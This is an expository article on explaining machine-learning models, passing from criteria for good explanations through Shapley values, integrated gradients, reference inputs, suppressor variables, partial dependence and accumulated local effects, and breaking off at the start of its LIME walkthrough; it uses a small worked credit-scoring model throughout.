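# What a Good Explanation of a Machine-Learning Model Should Provide

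## What is an explanation of a model, and what has been asked of it?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past examples how to turn inputs into a prediction, instead of following rules that a person wrote. A bank's model might predict an applicant's probability of default from their records, and a hospital's might predict a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. Each input variable is called a feature. Many models compute a number, called the score, which a threshold then turns into a decision. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained model and gives people some account of why it makes its predictions. The field that develops these methods is called explainable artificial intelligence or interpretable machine learning. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) uses the two names interchangeably because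 researchers have never agreed on how they differ.

People want explanations of models because accuracy figures leave out things they care about. Developers usually judge a model by comparing its predictions with known answers on data kept out of training. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that this comparison needs only predictions and answers, so anyone who also wants an interpretation must care about something the comparison misses, such as whether the model is fair or will still work when conditions change. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the test messages. An explanation of one prediction showed that it rested on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting"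 appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

Some models don't need an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, exempt systems whose mistakes have minor consequences, and systems for problems that people have studied and tested so well that they trust the output without one. Postcode sorting is one of their examples.

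### Explaining the model, not the world

Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as a presentation, in terms a human can understand, of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour. An explanation in this sense is about the model, not about the world the model makes predictions about. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. "Asthma lowered the prediction" is a true explanation of that model but terrible guidance about asthma. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) also distinguishes how a model works from how the world works, and puts "explanation" in quotation marks on the grounds that much of what is called an explanation would not qualify as a scientific one.

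Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define the field differently, as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. On that view, the model is a means of learning about something else, and this difference appears later in their criteria.

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as a lender's rejection of a particular loan application, and the model's behaviour on similar inputs. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. The two can differ because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, a feature that matters a great deal overall may hardly matter near one input, and vice versa.

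Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read them. Lipton's strictest test is whether someone could work through every calculation from the model's inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. Linear models, rule lists and decision trees have a reputation for being readable, but a large enough one fails this test, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow. When nobody can read a model, people construct an explanation from the finished model, usually called a post hoc explanation. According to Murdoch and colleagues, restricting a model to a readable form may make its predictions worse, while a post hoc explanation leaves the predictions unchanged but may describe the model wrongly.

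### A small credit model

A lender computes a risk score from four features, each of which is 0 or 1:

s = 4·H·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q

H stands for a short credit history, U for high utilisation (the applicant has drawn most of the available credit), D for a past delinquency (a seriously late payment), and Q for many recent inquiries from other lenders. The lender refuses credit when s is above 6. One applicant has all four features and scores 9.5. An explanation compares this applicant with a reference input, which has none of the features and scores 0. The formula is adapted from an example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), and the threshold is added here.

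The first term adds 4 only when an applicant has both a short history and high utilisation. Four yes-or-no features give sixteen possible applicants, and the lender refuses the three who combine a short history and high utilisation with a delinquency, many inquiries, or both. Anyone can read this model and check an explanation of it against the formula, which people cannot do with the models that need explaining.

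Four forms of explanation come up most often in what follows.

- An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, for how much each contributed to the prediction. One common method, the Shapley value, gives this applicant 2 for history, 2 for utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries.
- A surrogate is a simple model that someone fits to imitate a complicated one, everywhere or near one input. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a short weighted list of features around a single prediction.
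- A rule gives conditions that are enough for a certain output. Short history, high utilisation and a delinquency mean refusal here, whatever the inquiries.
- A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input and what the model would then have predicted. With a longer history and everything else the same, the score would be 5.5 and the lender would approve.

Nauta and colleagues distinguish fourteen types of explanation, including plots, typical examples and heatmaps laid over images. Lists of feature importance were the most common type in the papers they reviewed.

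The features in an explanation may differ from the ones the model uses. A text classifier may represent each word as a long string of numbers, while its explanation marks which words were present. An explanation of an image classifier may refer to patches of similar pixels. Explainers also merge related features, so a factor in an explanation may be one feature or several under one name. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo that groups several measures of credit history into one factor, so that the bank can give it to an applicant as a single reason.

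### Key factors and the input–output relationship

Two demands recur in most of this work. People want to know which few factors matter most to a prediction or to the model as a whole. They also want an understandable account of how the prediction changes when the inputs change, including the direction and size of the change and which features act jointly. An explanation can meet one of these demands without meeting the other.

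The attribution for the refused applicant gives its two largest numbers to delinquency and inquiries. This is a defensible account of what made the score high, since the method splits the 4 joint points evenly between history and utilisation. But anyone who uses the list to predict the effect of a change will be misled. The list gives history 2 points, but a longer history would lower the score by 4. Clearing the delinquency, the top item, would only bring the score down to 6.5, and removing the inquiries would leave it at 7, so the lender would still refuse in either case. A change in either of the two features at the bottom of the list would have got the applicant the loan.

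The counterfactual explanation describes exactly what a longer history would do, but it omits delinquency and inquiries, which together supply 5.5 of the 9.5 points. Computing a counterfactual for every feature does not settle the ranking either. Changing one feature at a time lowers the score by 4 for history, 4 for utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. Ranking features by the size of the drop therefore puts history and utilisation first, while the attribution puts them last. Both sets of numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and the phrase "most important factor" does not specify which is meant.

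The full formula of a large model contains the entire relationship between its inputs and outputs. But Ribeiro and colleagues observe that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no reader can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight.

Lay readers do conflate the two demands. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Each participant saw three explanations of the same case, one at a time: an attribution, a counterfactual explanation, and curves showing how the score would change as one feature varied and the rest stayed fixed. The interviewers then asked which three features had the biggest impact, whether a feature's current value had helped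 or hurt, what would happen if that value rose, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. None of the three explanations was enough to answer all four questions.

Participants mostly read correctly what an explanation did show, but then drew conclusions it didn't support. Four of the nine inferred a direction of change from the attribution, which supports only a ranking of the features. All nine ranked the features by the slope or shape of the curves, although the curves support a direction of change and not a ranking. Seven treated the features in the counterfactual explanation as the most important ones. Showing all three explanations side by side did not reliably help, because participants tended to settle on a favourite and use the others to confirm it. Nine interviews are too few to estimate how common these mistakes are in the population, but a few careless readers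 are unlikely to account for an error that every participant made.

### Four lists of criteria

Naming key factors and showing a relationship are requirements for what an explanation must contain. Researchers have also published lists of what makes an explanation good, and four of these lists include most of the proposed criteria.

Ribeiro and colleagues set out four "desired characteristics for explainers". An explanation should be interpretable, meaning that it gives a qualitative understanding of how the input variables relate to the response. What counts as interpretable depends on the reader. A specialist may cope with a small Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities linking them), while a lay reader may prefer a few weighted features. An explanation should also have local fidelity, meaning that it matches how the model behaves near the case being explained. They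 ask only for local fidelity because an explanation that was faithful everywhere would usually have to describe the model completely. The method should be model-agnostic, able to explain any model without using its internal workings. It should also offer a global perspective, which they try to provide by showing a few representative cases. Two years later, *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) gave a similar list under partly different names, with "generalizability" for the range of models a method can handle and "explanatory power" for the range of questions it can answer.

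Murdoch and colleagues list three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures the relationships the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they chose; a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want something different from the same model of genetic data. Predictive accuracy is a property of the model, not of the explanation, but Murdoch and colleagues include it because they want to learn about the world, and even a perfect description of a bad model teaches little about the data behind it. An applicant refused by a lender that used a poor model, however, might learn from an accurate explanation that the model is poor.

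*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects the mathematical formulas that papers use to measure explanations and finds that nearly all of them fall into four groups. Robustness is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Faithfulness is how well the explanation captures the model's actual decision-making. Complexity is the mental effort needed to use the explanation, although the formulas measure the explanation's size. Homogeneity is whether some other property, usually faithfulness, is equally good for different groups of people.

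The longest list comes from Nauta and colleagues, who reviewed 361 papers from major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced a new explanation method, about a third offered no evidence beyond hand-picked examples, and only about one in five tested the method on users. The twelve properties they propose all begin with "Co". Six concern content:

- correctness (in their phrase, "nothing but the truth")
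- completeness ("the whole truth")
- consistency (identical inputs get identical explanations)
- continuity (similar inputs get similar ones)
- contrastivity (the explanation helps answer "why not?" or "what if?")
- covariate complexity (its features, and the interactions between them, make sense to people)

Three properties concern presentation. Compactness is the explanation's size, composition is its format and organisation, and confidence is whether it comes with a measure of certainty. The last three concern the user. Context is the explanation's relevance to the user's needs, coherence is its agreement with what people already believe, and controllability is whether the user can influence it.

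Much of this repeats the same few ideas under different names. The table groups the names by idea and gives a plain term for each idea in the first column.

| Plain term and meaning | Ribeiro and colleagues | Murdoch and colleagues | Subhash and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: accurately represents the model's behaviour | local fidelity | descriptive accuracy | faithfulness, fidelity | correctness |
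| Coverage: how much of the behaviour it accounts for | global perspective (in part) | – | within faithfulness | completeness |
| Simplicity: short enough to take in | interpretable (in part) | – | complexity, compactness | compactness |
| Understandable features | interpretable (in part) | – | – | covariate complexity |
| Stability: changes little under small changes | – | a precondition, not a listed item | robustness, sensitivity | continuity, consistency |
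| Relevance: suits the audience and its question | interpretable (in part) | relevancy | – | context |
| Plausibility: seems convincing to people | – | – | rejected | coherence |
| Equal quality across groups | – | – | homogeneity | – |
| Works with any model | model-agnostic | – | – | – |
| The model itself predicts well | – | predictive accuracy | – | – |

Contrastivity, composition, confidence and controllability have no real partner among the main items of the other lists, so the table leaves them out.

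Some of the matches are loose. Subhash and colleagues write that their approach unifies the twelve properties into four. That seems fair for properties that a formula can capture, but hardly for controllability or context, which depend on a person. The two groups also disagree about plausibility. Subhash and colleagues don't count it as a property of explanations, because an implausible explanation can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it correctly describes a model that is wrong. Nauta and colleagues keep it on their list, as coherence, but warn against confusing it with correctness. The cell beside homogeneity is empty because Nauta and colleagues set fairness outside their scope.

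None of the four lists includes "names the key factors". Requiring an explanation to be both short and faithful comes closest. The input–output relationship does appear, in Ribeiro and colleagues' definition of "interpretable".

### The several meanings of "completeness"

"Completeness" causes more trouble than any other word in this literature because papers use it in different senses. For attributions, it often means that the values sum to the gap between the input's score and the reference score, as the applicant's do: 2 + 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of the field, describes both this use and another, in which a set of human-level concepts is complete if it is enough to recover the model's predictions. Nauta and colleagues use the word for how much of the model an explanation describes, which they divide into how much of the internal working it reveals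 and how well it agrees with the outputs. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* uses it to mean having enough detail about the model's variables and their values to understand what the model is doing. Shanklin and colleagues report that some papers use it as a synonym for faithfulness.

An explanation of even the small credit model can satisfy one of these meanings and not another. The attribution adds up exactly but doesn't show that history and utilisation matter only in combination. An attribution that assigned all 9.5 points to inquiries would also add up, but it would be false. A single rule covers every decision the lender can make, though it contains no numbers to add. Under this rule, the lender refuses anyone with a short history, high utilisation and at least one of the other two marks.

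Using three separate words avoids the confusion. Additivity means that the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the prediction at the reference input. Coverage means how much of the model's behaviour an explanation accounts for. Faithfulness means how accurately it represents that behaviour. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, would merge coverage and faithfulness into one criterion, fidelity, because they are so hard to test separately. That may be right about testing, but the merger hides the fact that an explanation can be faithful and still cover little of the model's behaviour. "Many recent inquiries add 2.5 points" is entirely true of the lender's model, but an applicant who knew only that would know very little about the refusal.

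## How can an explanation identify the factors that drive a prediction?

To identify the main factors behind a prediction, an explanation method needs a rule for measuring how much each feature matters. Several rules are common, and two of them have already ranked the refused applicant's features differently.

### Four measures of importance

Write f(x) for the model's score on the input x, and x′ for the reference input. The simplest measure removes one feature at a time. Set feature i to its reference value, leave the other features alone, and see how far the score falls:

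removal effect of i = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to x′ᵢ)

For the refused applicant, these are the drops of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 given in the previous section. History and utilisation have the same effect because removing either one cancels the whole 4·H·U term.

The gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. The lender's features are always 0 or 1, but the formula accepts fractions, so the gradient exists. For history it is 4·U, which equals 4 for this applicant. This rate and the other three match the removal effects. The two measures can differ when the output does not change at a constant rate as a feature changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient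 is zero, so the feature seems not to matter, but setting it to 0 would lower the output to 0.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Start from the reference input and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, in some order, noting how much each switch raises the score. Then average each feature's contribution over all possible orders. Four features have 24 orders. History adds 4 points in the twelve orders where utilisation comes before it and nothing in the other twelve, so its average is 2. The same goes for utilisation. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5 wherever they come. As a formula:

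φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The value function v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The factorials give the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves all the features together along a straight line from the reference to the input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

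IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

At a fraction α of the way, the applicant's history and utilisation both equal α, so the gradient for history is 4α, which rises steadily from 0 to 4 and averages 2.

| Measure | H | U | D | Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature from the applicant | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Gradient at the applicant | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
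| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients don't always agree. Take a model that outputs the smaller of two features, with values 1 and 3 and a reference of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the feature with value 1, because that feature is the smaller one all along the straight line from the reference to the input. The Shapley values are one half each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, but they argue that their own method, integrated gradients, is more practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so Shapley values would require averaging over far too many feature orders, whereas they say integrated gradients needs only 20 to 300 calls to the network.

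### Why the ranking reverses

The removal effects sum to 13.5, but the applicant's score is only 9.5 above the reference. The extra 4 arises because the joint term is counted in full for both history and utilisation. The Shapley value counts it once and splits it between them. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) explains that, in general, the Shapley value takes the amount each set of features adds beyond what its smaller subsets add, and divides it equally among the features in the set. In the credit model, these amounts are 4 for history and utilisation together, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries.

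The removal effect measures how much lower an applicant's score would be without one feature. The Shapley value divides the 9.5-point difference between this applicant and the reference among the features. History ranks first by removal effect and last by Shapley value because removing it lowers the score by 4 points, but the Shapley value splits those points between history and utilisation.

One could also start from the reference and add a single feature. That gives 0 for history, 0 for utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. *Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) relates removing features to logical necessity and adding them to logical sufficiency. In its example, a model outputs the larger of two features, and both features equal 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both have a removal effect of zero and neither is necessary, yet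 each is sufficient by itself. Removal therefore overcounts features that work only in combination and undercounts features that can substitute for each other. When Wang and colleagues compared attribution methods on image classifiers, no method was best at ranking features by both necessity and sufficiency.

Explaining the lender's decision rather than the score gives yet another answer. A short history and high utilisation are each necessary for this applicant's refusal, but delinquency and inquiries are not. No single feature is sufficient.

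The ranking also depends on what counts as one factor. If the lender merged history and utilisation into a single factor, that factor would have a Shapley value of 4 and rank first. This matters for credit notices because the bank procedure that Shanklin and colleagues examine groups features and uses a version of the Shapley value to choose the reasons.

### The axioms and the case against them

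Nobody has an answer key that lists the correct attributions for a real model. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from side effects of altering the inputs (a later section takes up such tests). They turned to axioms instead, meaning properties that any acceptable method should have. Four axioms do most of the work:

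- Additivity requires the attributions to sum to f(x) − f(x′). It rules out the removal effects and the gradient, which sum to 13.5 here.
- An unused feature must get zero. If changing a feature never changes the output, it deserves no credit. This rules out dividing the 9.5 points equally among all the columns in the lender's database.
- Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values. It rules out using one fixed order, since switching on history before utilisation would give history 0 and utilisation 4.
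- Linearity says that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs. It rules out splitting the total equally among the features the model uses, which would give each of the applicant's features 2.375.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that this equal split violates only one of the four axioms, linearity.

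Once someone has fixed the value function v, the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all four axioms, and people often cite this result as a reason to use it. But the result does not determine which v to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several versions in the literature that give very different attributions for the same prediction. They add that when features can take any numerical value, infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms, so singling one out requires more axioms. One of these, proportionality, applies when a model depends only on the sum of its features and the reference is zero; the attributions must then be proportional to the feature values. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ with values 5 and 1, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, which is the required ratio of five to one, while the Shapley values are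 170 and 46. The original proof that integrated gradients is unique also had gaps. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note published counterexamples to it and offer four other sets of axioms that do single the method out.

The axioms may not all be requirements for a good explanation, and linearity has the weakest claim to be one. Kumar and colleagues quote two game theorists who call its counterpart in game theory "mathematically convenient", and they doubt that adding two games together means much when the aim is to explain a model. They also show that when a model multiplies independent features centred on zero, the Shapley value gives every feature an equal share of the output, even if one value is far larger than the others. This equal split can be defended, because setting any one feature to zero would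 make the whole product zero, but it doesn't show the reader which value is unusual.

Il Idrissi and colleagues make the more basic objection that the axioms govern only how a method divides up the values of v, and no way of dividing them can correct for a badly chosen v. They regard additivity as the one usual axiom that matters for explanation, because it ties the numbers to the quantity people want to explain.

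*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a list that satisfies the axioms and still misleads. A model has two yes-or-no features. When the first is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. When the first is 0, the output is 1.5 if the second is 1 and −0.5 if it is 0. For the input where both are 1, the prediction can't change unless the first feature does. The Shapley values here are computed from the average output over all inputs that match on the known features. With nothing known, the average is 0.75, and learning the first feature raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. If the second feature is already known, the average is 1.25, and learning the first lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The Shapley value averages these two changes, so the first feature gets exactly 0, while the second gets 0.25.

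This result doesn't violate the axiom about unused features, because the model uses the second feature for other inputs. The numbers are correct as a description of how the prediction came to exceed the average, but they are useless for identifying which features keep the prediction from changing. Létoffé and colleagues attribute this problem to the value function and propose one based on whether a set of features guarantees the prediction.

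*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this sort of example. It covers methods that satisfy additivity and a form of linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values. For models as flexible as a typical neural network, someone who sees only the attributions may do no better than guessing at whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. The attributions depend partly on how the model behaves at the reference, far from the input, so two models can have the same attributions but behave in opposite ways near the input. Kumar and colleagues give a simple example. The model is 2 − (x − 1)², its average output over the population is 0, and a person with x = 1 scores 2. The single feature gets an attribution of +2, but any change in x would lower this person's score.

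The theorem rules out the common assumption that additivity makes an attribution safer for answering "what if" questions. For those, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs and observing the results. The theorem concerns the worst case, doesn't apply to a model known to be linear, and doesn't affect the accounting use of attributions.

### Choosing the reference input

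So far, every attribution of the applicant's score has used a reference applicant with none of the four features. Other references are just as easy to defend, and the table gives the Shapley values for some of them. The last row averages over a population in which each feature occurs in half of the applicants, independently of the other features.

| Reference | Its score | H | U | D | Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
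| None of the features | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| High utilisation only | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Delinquency only | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Population average | 3.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 5.75 |

The first two rows use the same model and applicant, and their references have the same score, but history ranks joint last in the first row and first in the second. A feature always gets an attribution of zero when the applicant and the reference have the same value for it, however much the score depends on it. For images, developers often use an all-black reference with integrated gradients. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula then gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, including the pixels of a black cat.

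Sundararajan and Najmi see this dependence as useful. A refused applicant probably cares most about things they can change, and if the reference matches them on everything else, all the credit goes to those things. The delinquency-only row does this for an applicant who can't erase a missed payment. The population average is a more neutral choice, but the comparison can be hard to interpret, as it is here, where no possible applicant to this lender has the average score of 3.75.

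In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the whole family of methods and conclude that none is free of assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who report attributions, so that readers can see the assumptions behind the numbers. Stating the reference input seems the minimum, because "Delinquency contributed 3 points" is incomplete without "compared with an applicant who has none of these marks".

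### Filling in correlated features

When a method averages over a population to compute v(S), the result can also depend on how it fills in the features outside S. Independent filling draws the missing values without regard to the known ones, while conditional filling draws them only from cases that match the known ones. The two give the same result if the features are unrelated, but can differ otherwise. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes the Shapley value more generally as a family of definitions, one for each choice of distribution.

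Suppose the lender in the last row of the table adds a column that duplicates utilisation, and the model never reads it. Under independent filling, history and utilisation keep their 1.5 points each and the copy gets 0. Under conditional filling, knowing the copy is as good as knowing utilisation, so the values become 1.67 for history and 0.67 each for utilisation and its copy. The copy and history have both gained credit, although the model computes what it did before. The calculation follows an argument by Kumar and colleagues, who point out that two fairness audits of the same model could produce different figures simply because one included a redundant feature.

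The same thing happened when Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but conditional filling gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. They also found that conditional filling based directly on the training records gives all features the same attribution when every value in the data is unique, as measurements with many decimal places tend to be.

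Filling in features independently creates inputs that could not exist. If one feature is the product of two others, drawing it independently almost always gives a value that doesn't equal that product. The attributions then depend on the model's output for inputs unlike any in its training data, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which a model discriminates against real people but not on the artificial inputs, so its attributions look fair.

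Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the purpose. For a loan applicant, they recommend independent filling, which is true to the model. They trained a model on LendingClub loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set as many as ten of them to the population mean in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent filling. The experiment illustrates their argument, but its result was almost guaranteed because their model was linear in the log odds. For such a model, the attribution from independent filling is by definition the change that results from setting a feature to its mean.

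"True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommends conditional filling, which is true to the data, for a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response. Its experiment used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The trained model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional filling spread credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. On this view, the axiom that unused features should get no credit suits the applicant but not the biologist, who doesn't care which of several equivalent genes one model used.

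### Importance to the model and association with the outcome

A feature can be important to a model without being related to the outcome, though many people infer a relation from importance. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show that this inference fails for most popular explanation methods, even when the model is as good as it can be. Their argument relies on suppressor variables, which are features that have no relation to the outcome but help a model remove noise from another feature that is related to it.

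*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a very simple example. A model must predict a signal s from two features, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where d is a disturbance. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s perfectly. If s is 1 and d is 3, then with a reference of zero the attributions are +4 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. The attribution for x₂ is nearly as large in magnitude as the one for x₁, even though x₂ carries no information about s.

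Haufe and colleagues give a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model will use age to correct the reading. If an explanation then assigns importance to age, a doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with the disease may reject a sound model, and a researcher who doesn't know this may report age as a new risk factor. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex could make a similar mistake, because the model may be using sex to remove its influence from some other feature. According to the analyses they cite, the gradient, LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all give importance to suppressors such as age, although for Shapley values this can depend on the value function. Readable models have the same problem, since people can see the weights in x₁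 − x₂ and still misinterpret them.

In defense of the attribution, the model does use age. Its predictions get worse without it, so an explanation that left age out would misdescribe the model. Chen and colleagues hold that most applications call for an account of the model itself, and by that standard the attribution is correct. *cc-Shapley* (2026) accepts much of the criticism but also warns against the opposite error of crediting only features that are related to the outcome on their own, since two features can be informative together even when neither is informative alone.

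Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that a developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs this information. But they question what "uses" means. The model x₁ − x₂ always outputs s, so its output is unrelated to x₂ across the population, even though x₂ is in the formula.

The reply justifies the attributions but not the conclusions people draw from them. A model can rely on age even when age is unrelated to the disease it predicts. An attribution is evidence only of what the model relies on, and a claim about the world needs separate evidence about how the data arose.

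### What a list of key factors is good for

A list of factors can reveal a flaw that an accuracy figure does not, as it did for the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined, which was 94% accurate but relied on words such as "Posting". To explain a message, LIME deletes words from it at random, runs the classifier on each altered version, and gives more weight to the versions closest to the original. It then fits a short list of weighted words to the results. A developer who sees "Posting" on that list can tell that something is wrong without knowing whether the word's exact weight is right or how the method split a joint effect. Ribeiro and colleagues also compare two classifiers for this task and find that the one with higher validation accuracy is much the worse of the two, which is easy to see when their explanations are side by side.

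The list alone did not prove the fault. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that attributions do not show whether a feature is a shortcut or a suppressor. A watermark on an image might get importance because the model uses it as a clue to the answer or to cancel out a disturbance. A count of the training messages showed that "Posting" was a clue in that data, since nearly all the messages containing it were in the atheism group. Anyone who has seen a newsgroup message knows that the word comes from the header.

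The explanation also pointed to an obvious repair, removing the headers, but this was not enough. The classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters, which would not help it classify messages from anyone else.

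## How can an explanation show how predictions change with the inputs?

A refused applicant deciding what to change needs to know how the score responds, whereas the developer who found "Posting" on a list of words needed only the name of the word. A full account of how the score responds has five parts: direction (whether the score rises or falls as a feature rises), size (how far it moves), shape (whether it moves steadily, levels off or turns back), joint effects (when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another), and range (the inputs for which the description holds).

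Common sense is a poor guide to how a trained model's predictions change with its inputs. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) trained a model on public loan data and found an applicant using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve this applicant only if that figure fell below 50.4% or to between 65.1% and 67.7%, so it would approve them at 66% but not at 55%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only change in income that would lead to approval was a decrease of at least 581.

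### Coefficients and curves

In a linear model, each feature has one coefficient, which gives the direction and size of its effect on the prediction for every input. Each effect is always a straight line, and there are no joint effects. If the lender used 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5Q, replacing a short history with a longer one would lower any applicant's score by 2.

An additive model replaces each straight line with a curve:

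f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

In an additive model, a reader can see the effect of changing a feature from that feature's curve alone, because the other features don't alter the effect. The lender's actual model is not additive, since the effect of history depends on utilisation.

For other models, people draw similar curves from the finished model's predictions. The best-known kind is the partial dependence plot, which Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, sets out and criticises. Set feature j to a value z in every record of the data, leave the rest of each record alone, run the model on all of them and average:

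PDⱼ(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(z, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

Here n is the number of records, and xᵢ,₋ⱼ stands for the other features of record i. Suppose each of the lender's four features occurs in half of the applicants, independently of the others. The average score is then 2.75 with a long history and 4.75 with a short one, so the plot shows a rise of 2. But the score would rise by 4 for applicants with high utilisation and would not change for the others. An individual conditional expectation plot, which has a separate line for each applicant, would show the two groups.

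Correlated features cause a different problem. Apley gives an example with 200 records in which two features, x₁ and x₂, are nearly equal. To compute the curve at x₁ = 0.3, partial dependence averages the model's output over every value of x₂ in the data, though records with x₁ = 0.3 all have x₂ close to 0.3. The training data don't constrain a flexible model's output for the other combinations. Averaging only over records with x₁ near 0.3 avoids those combinations, but the curve then mixes the effects of both features. For the model x₁ + x₂, it would rise by about 2 for each unit of x₁, although changing x₁ alone raises the output by 1.

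Apley's solution, accumulated local effects, averages changes in the output instead of the output itself:

ALEⱼ(z) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | xⱼ = t] dt − constant, with t running from the bottom of the feature's range up to z

In practice, the procedure requires no calculus. It divides the feature's range into intervals. For each record in an interval, it runs the model with the feature at the interval's upper end and again at its lower end, keeping the record's other values, and takes the difference. It then averages the differences within each interval, adds up the averages from the lowest interval upwards, and shifts the curve so that its mean is zero. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which introduces a rule-based prediction method, uses twenty intervals with about equal numbers of records. The procedure takes two runs of the model per record, while partial dependence takes one run per record for every point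 on the curve. For x₁ + x₂, the procedure gives the correct slope of 1.

The result is still an average, and it joins changes measured on different records, so it may not show how the prediction for any one person would change across the whole range. Apley also defines a version for pairs of features that shows their joint effect beyond their separate curves. He doesn't expect people to plot larger groups, because they are hard to interpret.

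### LIME: a simple model fitted near one input

LIME describes the relationship around a single case. The procedure of Ribeiro and colleagues has four steps.

1. Describe the case by components that a person can understand and that are either on or off, such as words or patches of an image. This is the interpretable representation, x′.
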